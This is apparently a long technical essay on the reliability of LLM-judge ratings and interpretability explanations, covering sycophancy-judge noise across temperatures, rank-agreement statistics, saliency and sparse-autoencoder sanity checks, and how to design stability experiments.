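| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | −9.22 | −8.52 | −5.78 | 6.04 | 9.70 | 9.88 | 9.50 |
| Standard deviation between responses | 1.31 | 2.76 | 5.64 | 4.30 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 2.69 |

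The mean ratings of levels −1 and 0 differ by almost 12 points, but those of the top three levels lie within 0.4 points of each other, and the most rewritten of the three has the lowest mean. Bohacek and colleagues call the levels "cleanly separable in the aggregate", which is not true of these three. Their rho of 0.887 between level and rating does not reveal this, because rho would still be 0.96 if a judge gave the same rating to everything at the top three levels and ordered the other levels perfectly.

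### Thirty responses at three temperatures

For the temperature test, Bohacek and colleagues took ten responses from each of levels −3, 0 and +3. The judge rated every response five times at each of three temperatures, for 450 ratings in all.

| Temperature | Mean standard deviation per response | Median | Rho between mean rating and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.884 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.893 |
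| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.881 |

The noise was concentrated in a minority of the responses. At temperature 0.5 the median standard deviation was zero, so at least 16 of the 30 responses received five identical ratings, and the standard deviations of the other 14 or fewer averaged at least 1.26. The responses with varying ratings were probably mostly neutral, since ratings near the ends of the scale have less room to vary.

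The published standard deviations also seem slightly too low, apparently because the formula used divides by n instead of n − 1. The median at temperature 1.0 is 0.445 before rounding, which is halfway between 0.40 and 0.49. Dividing by n gives those two values when one or two of the five ratings differ from the rest by a point. The usual formula, which divides by n − 1, would make all the standard deviations 12% larger.

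Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the judge keeps the relative ranking despite noise in individual ratings. This is right for the three levels, but the ten responses in each level share a rank, so rho does not test their order, which leaves out 135 of the 435 pairs. Rho also does not compare the temperatures with each other. The published values guarantee only that the mean ratings at temperatures 0 and 1 correlate at 0.56 or more.

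Rho could hardly have reached 1 in this test, because it would have been 0.94 even if the judge had separated the three levels perfectly but given every response a different mean rating. Sampling noise cannot explain the rest of the shortfall, because rho is no higher at temperature 0, where there is almost no noise. A more likely cause is that the judge consistently rated some neutral responses as highly as the flattering ones, as the median rating of 8 at level 0 suggests.

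### One rating instead of five

Rho stayed steady for two reasons. Averaging five independent ratings divides the standard deviation by √5, so a standard deviation of 1 point falls to 0.45. The mean ratings at the chosen levels are also far apart, differing by 15.3 points between levels −3 and 0 and by 3.5 points between levels 0 and +3.

The table shows how often a user would put two responses in the wrong order if each response's long-run rating equalled the mean for its level and the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

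| Levels compared | Gap | Wrong order, one rating each | Wrong order, five ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 0 | 15.26 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 and +3 | 3.46 | 0.7% | 0% |
| −3 and −2 | 0.70 | 31% | 13% |
| +1 and +2 | 0.18 | 45% | 39% |

The first two rows are the comparisons in the temperature test, where even a single rating is nearly always enough. In the last row, five ratings are little better than chance. Assuming a normal distribution is crude near +10, the maximum rating, but the gap would have a similar effect under any reasonable assumption.

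Single ratings are also risky near a threshold. If a developer flags every response rated above 7, a response whose long-run average rating is 8 would go unflagged 16% of the time with one rating and about 1% of the time with the average of five.

A standard deviation of 1 can be negligible or can make the ratings useless, depending on the gaps between the items a user wants to distinguish. The coefficient of variation (CV) doesn't measure noise against those gaps, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. It also suits this scale badly, because zero is the midpoint and the CV grows as the mean approaches zero. With the same standard deviation of 1 point, a response averaging 9.5 has a CV of 11% and one averaging 0.2 has a CV of 500%.

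*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as a judge to score 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the full range of the models' scores but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore advises reading the ranking as broad tiers.

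### Other judges, and what averaging cannot fix

Other tests also found that judges are consistent at low temperatures. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items at temperature 0, and the correlation between its scores at temperatures 0 and 0.3 was 0.96. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

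*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports two measures of judge inconsistency that barely changed between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. For one Qwen model on the harder test set, the first measure was always 0.378 or 0.379. But both measures are calculated over a whole test set, so they can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

A judge's self-agreement also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a set of chatbot conversations, three judges scored between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent one gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

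Setting the temperature to zero can replace noise with bias. Suppose a judge's probabilities are 60% for a rating of 9 and 40% for a rating of 6. At temperature 1, its ratings average 7.8. At temperature 0, it always answers 9, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratings no longer reflect the 40% probability of a 6. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from Miller, who strongly advises against evaluating language models at temperature 0.

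Averaging preserves information about the judge's uncertainty, but it removes only the variation between repeats. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repeats of the same grading had a standard deviation of 43 points (a variance of 1,877). For the 11 judges also tested at temperature 0, the sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of that variance.

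The judges' average grades differed far more, with 219 points between the most lenient and the most severe. Lowering the temperature to 0 shifted no judge's average by more than 9 points. Repeated grading by the same judge does little to reduce the effect of such differences, according to Sunkavalli's variance estimates. A single grade from a randomly chosen judge has a standard deviation of about 98 points around the average grade of many such judges. Averaging three grades from that judge reduces this to 92, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 88.

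### The judge and the linear probe

Bohacek and colleagues also built a detector without sampling noise. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Llama's activity at one layer into 65,536 features, and kept those whose average activation rose steadily with the level of sycophancy or of rejection. A linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations, then labels each response sycophantic, neutral or rejecting. The same activations always give the same label, so the probe would show variation from sampling only if it were run on newly written responses.

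The probe was also more accurate. Its best version labelled 98.3% of the responses correctly, compared with 54–55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60–64% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Noise is probably not the main reason for this gap. The "correct" labels are the rewriting levels, and the probe learned from examples with those labels. But the judges were told to look for agreement with the user's premise, and to lean towards "sycophancy" when unsure whether the response validated the premise at all. A judge that called every neutral response sycophantic and got everything else right would score 67%. Bohacek and colleagues say that the neutral responses lean towards sycophancy.

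The rewrites also seem to have added flattery rather than agreement with the user. On a separate scale from 0 to 4, a judge's ratings of overt flattery rose from 1.20 at level 0 to 4.00 at level +3, while its ratings of conformity with the user's beliefs fell from 1.56 to 0.96. The total activation of the probe's features correlated with flattery at 0.75 and with belief conformity at 0.03. The probe and the judges were therefore measuring partly different things, and collecting more ratings per response would not have made them agree.

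### Importance scores that models state

Language models were much less consistent when researchers prompted them to rate how important something is. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) wanted models to use a short description of each person to predict that person's survey answers. To choose what to include in the description, they had a model score each of the survey's other questions from 0 to 100 for its importance in predicting the target answer. The model generated these scores as text. They were not computed from its internal activity or from how its predictions change when a question is left out.

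The test covered six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and four surveys with 207 to 582 variables each. For each survey, Fröhling and colleagues chose 20 target questions. They repeated the scoring 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models, and used Kendall's W to measure agreement among all the rankings.

To compute W, rank the n items in each of m runs and add up each item's ranks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these rank sums and their mean, then

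W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every run gives the same order. Suppose three runs rank four items (1, 2, 3, 4), (1, 3, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3). The rank sums are 4, 6, 9 and 11, and their mean is 7.5. The squared differences from that mean add up to S = 29, so W is 348/540 = 0.64. Tied scores need a correction that makes the denominator smaller, and Fröhling and colleagues applied it.

Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the relationship between W and r̄, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs:

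W = ((m − 1)r̄ + 1) / m

In the example, the three pairs have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so r̄ is 0.47 and W is again 0.64. By the same relationship, unrelated rankings have an average W of 1/m, so a W of 0.5 means no agreement between two runs but a moderate correlation among 100.

Fröhling and colleagues found mean values of W between 0.25 and 0.5, which for 100 runs correspond to average correlations between 0.24 and 0.49. Larger Llama models were generally more consistent, but the largest Qwen model was the least consistent in its family.

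Agreement was highest on the survey with the fewest variables, possibly because its questions differed more in importance. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a high W is easier to reach when there are fewer possible rankings, but this is doubtful because the chance level of 1/m does not depend on the number of items.

### Why the judge looked so much more stable

The two cases probably differ most in how widely spaced the rated items are. Bohacek and colleagues tested responses from the two ends and the middle of a scale they had built. A survey has hundreds of questions, many of which have little to do with the target, so their importance scores are likely to be close together. An average correlation of 0.24 between runs implies that the noise variance is about three times the variance of the lasting differences between questions, while at 0.49 the two are about equal.

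The statistics also treat averaging differently. The judge's rho compares the mean of five ratings with a fixed level, while W compares single runs with one another. If single runs correlate at r, averages of m runs correlate at about

m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Averaging over five runs would raise correlations of 0.24 and 0.49 to 0.62 and 0.83, and averaging over 100 would raise them to 0.97 and 0.99. Fröhling and colleagues averaged each question's scores over all runs before choosing the top five, so their final rankings were probably much more repeatable than expected from W. They do not state the temperature they used, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much temperature contributed.

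*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that W measures agreement among rankings, whether or not what they agree on is important. For example, descriptions built from the questions with the highest averaged importance scores led to worse predictions of the survey answers than descriptions built from the questions that correlated most strongly with the target in the survey data.

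## Stable scores that do not describe the model

An explainer that scores each token by its position in the prompt, with 1 for the first token and 2 for the second, would have a CV of zero and perfect agreement between runs. So would one that scores tokens by their number of letters. The position scores also stay the same if someone retrains the model, loads a different model or swaps a word for a synonym, so they contain no information about any model.

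An index built only from stability has the same weakness. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance an explanation moves after small changes, such as noise in the input or an update to the model. An explainer that gives every feature the same score has a Δ of zero, so it gets the highest possible index, 1. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index to complement tests of faithfulness.

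In the benchmark by Sengupta and colleagues, measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information scored consistently higher than SHAP and gradient methods. This is a weak reason to prefer them as explanations, because mutual information describes a whole data set and so should change little when one input does. Sengupta and colleagues class it as a non-explanatory baseline.

### Noise limits what a score can predict

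Instability is more informative than stability, because it puts a ceiling on how well a score can track anything else. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats a measured score X as a lasting part L plus random noise. The reliability R is the share of X's variance that comes from L, which is what the ICC estimates. Let Y be anything the score is supposed to predict, such as how much the answer changes when someone deletes a token. If the noise has nothing to do with Y, it raises the variance of X without adding to the covariance of X and Y, so

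corr(X, Y) = √R × corr(L, Y)

No correlation exceeds 1, so corr(X, Y) cannot exceed √R.

Van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores for Pythia features had an ICC of 0.178 across random draws of passages. Someone who used the scores from one draw to predict which features steer the model best could expect a correlation of at most 0.42, the square root of 0.178, even if the features' average scores over many draws predicted steering perfectly.

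A correlation can exceed the ceiling by luck in a small sample, or because both scores were computed from the same passages and share some of their noise. The ceiling applies only to variation that is noise. For example, the correlation of 0.15 between explanations from retrained CamemBERT models reflects differences between the models, so it limits how well one model's explanation can describe what all the models have in common, but not how well each explanation describes its own model.

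A score's reliability limits how strongly it can correlate with the effect of deleting tokens, but doesn't guarantee a minimum correlation. The position explainer has a reliability of 1, so its maximum possible correlation is 1, but its correlation could still be zero.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

One way to check whether an explanation depends on the model is to break the model and compute the explanation again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, one layer or block at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and measured the rank correlation (rho) between its pixel scores and those of the original. A high rho is a bad result in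 this test, because the randomised network has lost what it learned.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

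For two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues calculated rho from signed scores or absolute values. With signed scores, rho fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the maps still resembled the originals, and a viewer could make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of randomisation. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, which randomisation does not change. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Original gradients of 2, −1 and 1 give scores of 0, −0.1 and 0.9, while random gradients of −1, 1 and −2 give 0, 0.1 and −1.8. Rho between the two sets of scores is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values.

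Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which memorised over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. An edge detector is as repeatable as the position explainer but more dangerous, because objects have edges, so its output looks like a sensible explanation.

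However, the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients passed, and so did Guided Backpropagation, whose maps now highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Its original failure therefore shows only that its maps can be insensitive to the model on some images.

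*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) measured stability using max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation under small changes to the input. Randomising an image model's weights stopped the model from working but left max-sensitivity almost unchanged. It increased infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to changes in the input.

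*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.) A researcher computes some measure of how well an explanation fits the trained model, then does the same for B randomised models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

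With one random model, p cannot fall below 0.5, and at least 19 are needed for p to reach 0.05. If the measure is the rho between two runs, the position explainer scores 1 on the trained model and on every random one. Its p is therefore 1, so its perfect stability is no evidence that it describes the trained model.

### Feature descriptions for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the model in tests of machine-written feature descriptions. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

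- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same randomised model, but with its original token embeddings;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector in place of each token.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to the chance level of 0.5. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

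Random models may do so well because a word such as "bacteria" always enters the model as the same vector, even without training, and random layers pass on much of that information. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "bacteria", and such a feature is easy to describe. The control supports this explanation, because the scores collapse when it breaks the link between words and vectors.

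Heap and colleagues found more evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from early to late layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it tended to stay low, so the features responded to one or a few tokens.

The high scores for random models may be accurate, since a random network does preserve word identity and the descriptions may be reporting that. But a high average cannot show that the features come from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they cite two earlier comparisons that favoured trained ones. In one-layer language models, description scores separated trained from random networks well. In models of chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained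 network. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data, whereas rare patterns in language often correspond to meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activity. They fixed the decoder at random directions in one baseline and the encoder at random weights in another. In a third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

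The table shows results for one SAE architecture, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy is how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession, from a single feature. The causal editing test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (Parisians still speak French).

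| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing, or no edit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the scores they cite come from two different baselines. The random decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAEs, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. No single baseline did this well on both tests. Across two architectures and three combinations of model and layer, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

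In the last row of the table, the random decoder's 0.55 is close to no effect, because an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts alone and so scores 0.5 by definition. On a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones, so causal editing could hardly have distinguished them there.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline but also the least random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature of the model, but within the 0.8 limit it can turn far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits. At 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3, the probing score fell slightly to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68, so the looseness of the limit explains only a little of the result.

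Feature descriptions are a similar case. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features and predicted which passages activate them, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. But this test depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

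This result is still serious for anyone who cites a high description score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. The average score is very repeatable (Chanin found a CV of 0.5% or less across seeds in a similar test), yet keeping every direction near a random starting point lowers it by only 0.02. To address the possible objection that features carry meaning in groups and shouldn't be tested singly, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with five features at a time. The best baselines scored 3.0% to 7.9% below the trained SAEs. They describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

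### Whether stability is part of faithfulness

Some researchers think stability deserves more credit than this. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) pointed out that the field had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, so what it should include is open to debate. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) include stability in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, arguing that a faithful method should not rank tokens very differently for two inputs that the model treats as similar.

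To test this, Yin and colleagues replace words with synonyms while keeping the model's output score within a set margin. They search for the replacements that change the token ranking most, then report rho between the original ranking and the most changed one. They also measure comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's score falls after they remove the tokens a method ranks highest. Here are some of their results for BERT, a language model they trained to classify Yelp reviews.

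| Method | Comprehensiveness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion (blanks one token at a time) | 0.480 | 0.662 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 0.793 |
| VaPGD (their own method) | 0.285 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | −0.254 |

LIME is the best of these methods at finding tokens that matter to the prediction, but it is by far the least stable apart from random scores. Across all eight real methods in the BERT experiment, comprehensiveness and stability are nearly unrelated, with a rho of 0.05 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.26 on the other two data sets. The position explainer would have a stability of 1, higher than any method in the table. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites this study in arguing that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, but these figures give that argument little support.

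Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, make the stronger claim that attention weights are too unstable to be a faithful explanation and that a more stable substitute would be more faithful. Their substitute must lead to nearly the same predictions as the original attention and share most of its top-ranked tokens, and small changes to its weights must not alter the prediction much. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, draw the same conclusion about an extended version.

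The third condition concerns the prediction, not the explanation. In the ideal case Hu and colleagues describe, no change to the weights, however large, affects the prediction. But then the prediction does not depend on the weights, so the weights cannot explain it. Hu and colleagues also report better results on other measures of interpretability, so their evidence does not come from stability alone.

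In their opening example, a classifier with ordinary attention rated "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. After two synonym swaps, it rated "This movie is just plain terrible" as positive with 59.2% confidence. Its attention changed too, and an explanation that stayed the same would have hidden the change in prediction.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) objects to stability tests mainly because scores may change when the model's reasoning changes, even if the method is reliable. An unchanged prediction does not rule this out, since even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time when there are only two options. Suppose a classifier labels "a dull and horrible film" negative because of "horrible". If it has never seen "dreadful", it might label "a dull and dreadful film" negative because of "dull". A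 faithful attribution would move from one word to the other, so it would score worse on a stability test.

Yin and colleagues' test keeps the model's score nearly constant, which is stricter than keeping only the label, but they acknowledge that low stability could still come from either the model or the method. Sengupta and colleagues recognise that a faithful explainer must be unstable if the model changes abruptly. Conversely, *φ-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing and robust training can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful.

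The critics seem right about changed inputs, but their objection does not apply when the model and input stay the same, because the model's reasoning has not changed. LIME samples at random, so some of its near-zero stability on Yelp is presumably noise, which a search for the worst case would pick out. Running LIME several times on each unchanged review would show how much of the instability is noise.

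### Agreement between different methods

Some researchers compare methods instead of runs, reasoning that an explanation is more credible if another method gives the same ranking. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured this agreement on five text data sets by computing Kendall's tau between the token rankings of attention and five attribution methods. The classifiers were DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions.

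Agreement between methods depended heavily on the classifier. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, so they should give similar rankings. On movie-review sentences, their average tau was 0.81 for the BiLSTM but only 0.04 for DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP agreed much more closely with integrated gradients, the method it builds on (0.97 and 0.50, respectively). High agreement can therefore reflect shared code and shared errors, just as two copies of the position explainer would agree perfectly.

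Low agreement between methods does not prove error either. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, since each method may capture a different part of the model's behaviour. They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition.

That advice has its own risk, because people judge explanations by how plausible they are rather than how faithful. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question little weight, so most people would reject it.

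### Removing tokens and changing components

A more direct test changes something the explanation rates as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness, which Mabrok and Zafari have not reported for the Influence Score, does this by removing top-ranked tokens. Sufficiency keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the prediction remains. The position explainer would have no built-in advantage on either test.

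The main weakness of removing words is that it leaves broken sentences, which the model rarely or never saw in training. The prediction may change because the input is strange, not because the missing word was important. Removal can also separate words that work together. In one negative review, the meaning depended on "not" and "hold" together, but comprehensiveness ranked "hold" as less important than "will".

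Results also depend on how the researcher removes a word. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on BERT. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over likely replacements for it, and HEDGE replaces the other words with padding. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
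| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar other methods are to it, not how faithful they are to the model. They advise against using such tests to rank methods. That advice is sound when the results are this close, but a removal test can still show that a method does no better than random scores.

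Yin and colleagues avoid broken sentences by leaving every word in place and adding noise to the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens. They rate an explanation higher when less noise is needed to change the prediction. VaPGD scored best on all three data sets with both of their models. But Ju and colleagues' warning applies here too, because VaPGD finds important tokens with the same method the test uses, projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for the most damaging noise.

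Researchers can also intervene inside the model, as in activation patching. This leaves the text intact, but the result again depends on what replaces the original activity, as the circuit errors for Llama showed. Intervening on SAE features also requires choosing which features to change. In the causal editing test, the software learns which of 73,728 features to swap. With so many to choose from, it may find a combination that works even if no single feature is meaningful, which could help explain the soft-frozen decoder's high score.

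In the clearest test, Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activity generated from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. Because they knew the true features, they could check how many each SAE found. When all features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features (BatchTopK found 3). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

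Success on artificial data may not carry over to real models. On Gemma's real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and its randomised versions again came close to the trained one. The artificial features were also independent, unlike those in a language model.

The choice of test therefore remains open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says this is because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the purpose of an explanation, and any rules about what it must disclose, can justify choosing one test over another. Its case study is a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell applicants why a lender turned them down. A lender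 could ask whether the application would have succeeded if the stated reasons had not applied. The position explainer would fail that test if it gave every applicant the same reasons, because the decision would often have been the same without them.

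## How to design a stability check

Mabrok and Zafari ran their temperature test with one prompt and apparently one text per temperature, so they could not distinguish an effect of temperature from random variation between samples. A fully crossed design with 20 prompts, five temperatures and ten seeds would separate the two. Every prompt runs at every temperature with every seed, for a total of 1,000 runs, and each run produces a score for every token.

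The prompts should be sampled from the kind the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Each prompt should be run with several seeds because sampling noise can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling, and warns that researchers who take only one sample per prompt can mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt.

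The runs should also be done in random order. If all the runs at temperature 0.3 happened on Monday and all those at 1.5 on Friday, a change in the provider's servers in between would look like an effect of temperature. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that two different backends had served one of its models during a test at temperature zero.

### Fixed text and regenerated text

Separating the explainer's noise from the effect of newly sampled text takes two experiments.

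In the fixed-text experiment, the researcher saves one text for each of the 100 combinations of prompt and temperature, then scores it ten times, changing only the explainer's seed, so any disagreement between the scores is explainer noise. In the regenerated-text experiment, the model writes ten new texts for each combination, and the researcher scores each text once with a new explainer seed. Disagreement then comes from both explainer noise and text sampling. If the two are independent, their variances add. For example, if a token's score has a standard deviation of 4 with fixed text and 5 with regenerated text, text sampling contributes a standard deviation of √(25 − 16) = 3.

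For a deterministic method, such as the Influence Score, two repetitions of the fixed-text experiment are enough to check the code. Rescoring a saved text with a different temperature setting is also useful. If the scores change and the method doesn't use temperature-adjusted probabilities, the software is probably regenerating the text.

How to analyze the seeds depends on what they control. An explainer seed might select the same SHAP background sample for every prompt, which would shift all the scores together. Seed is then a factor like temperature, with its own interactions. But if the seed controls the generated text, using the same seed for two prompts doesn't make their texts related, so the ten runs are interchangeable repeats. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings of learners' English, treats repeated runs as interchangeable.

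### Matching tokens and layers

When each run generates new text, a researcher can compare only the prompt's tokens one by one. For the generated tokens, the researcher has to compare one summary per run, such as their average score or the share of the total score that falls on the prompt. Layers are easier to compare because layer 12 is the same layer in every run, but its average score still depends on the text.

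A stability check also has to control for text length, because the Influence Score and similar scores tend to rise with it. The simplest solution is to cut all the texts to the same number of tokens before scoring them, since scores computed on the full texts would still include effects on the deleted tokens. If the texts have to keep their natural lengths, the researcher can check whether longer ones score higher. Kishore did this with simulated ratings that contained a deliberate bonus for length. A regression on length revealed the bonus, but none of the reliability and agreement statistics did.

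When prompts are reworded, the researcher has to match words by identity, not position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often the most important word changed after small edits to a text. Their published formula compares the word's position in the two texts. If "horrible" is the most important word in "The film was truly horrible", deleting "truly" makes it the fourth word instead of the fifth, so the formula counts a change even if "horrible" is still the most important word. For BERT and RoBERTa, the measured change rate was 83% when words were deleted and about 3% when they were replaced with synonyms. Shifted positions could explain part of that gap. But translating the text into German and back also moves words, and its rate was about 3% too, so the code may have matched words in some other way.

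### An invented data set

The scores below are invented, and there are far fewer of them than the full design would produce. They cover one chosen token in each of four prompts, at three temperatures, with two regenerated texts for each combination of prompt and temperature.

| Prompt | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39, 41 | 44, 40 | 41, 47 |
| B | 61, 59 | 64, 68 | 67, 61 |
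| C | 81, 79 | 80, 84 | 87, 93 |
| D | 99, 101 | 104, 100 | 113, 107 |

The analysis starts with the coefficient of variation (CV) for each prompt at each temperature. The CV of all 24 scores together is 33%, but this mostly measures how much the prompts differ. Within a single prompt and temperature, the CV is never above 10%.

| Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Average CV |
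|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 1.4 | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 73 | 2.8 | 4.3% |
| 1.5 | 77 | 4.2 | 6.2% |

If some runs fail, perhaps because the model refuses to answer, there may be too few scores left to calculate a CV. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the spread as undefined when fewer than two valid responses remain. Recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

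The next step is to measure rank agreement between seeds, using the scores of all the prompt's tokens. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of runs for each prompt and temperature, and the researcher averages Spearman's rho over them. The researcher then compares this average with the average for pairs of runs at different temperatures. If rho averages 0.80 at the same temperature and 0.79 across temperatures, temperature hardly affects the order of the tokens. If it falls to 0.55 across temperatures, temperature reorders them. Longer prompts make this step more informative because the standard deviation of rho between unrelated rankings falls from 0.5 for five tokens to 0.23 for 20.

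### A temperature trend within each prompt

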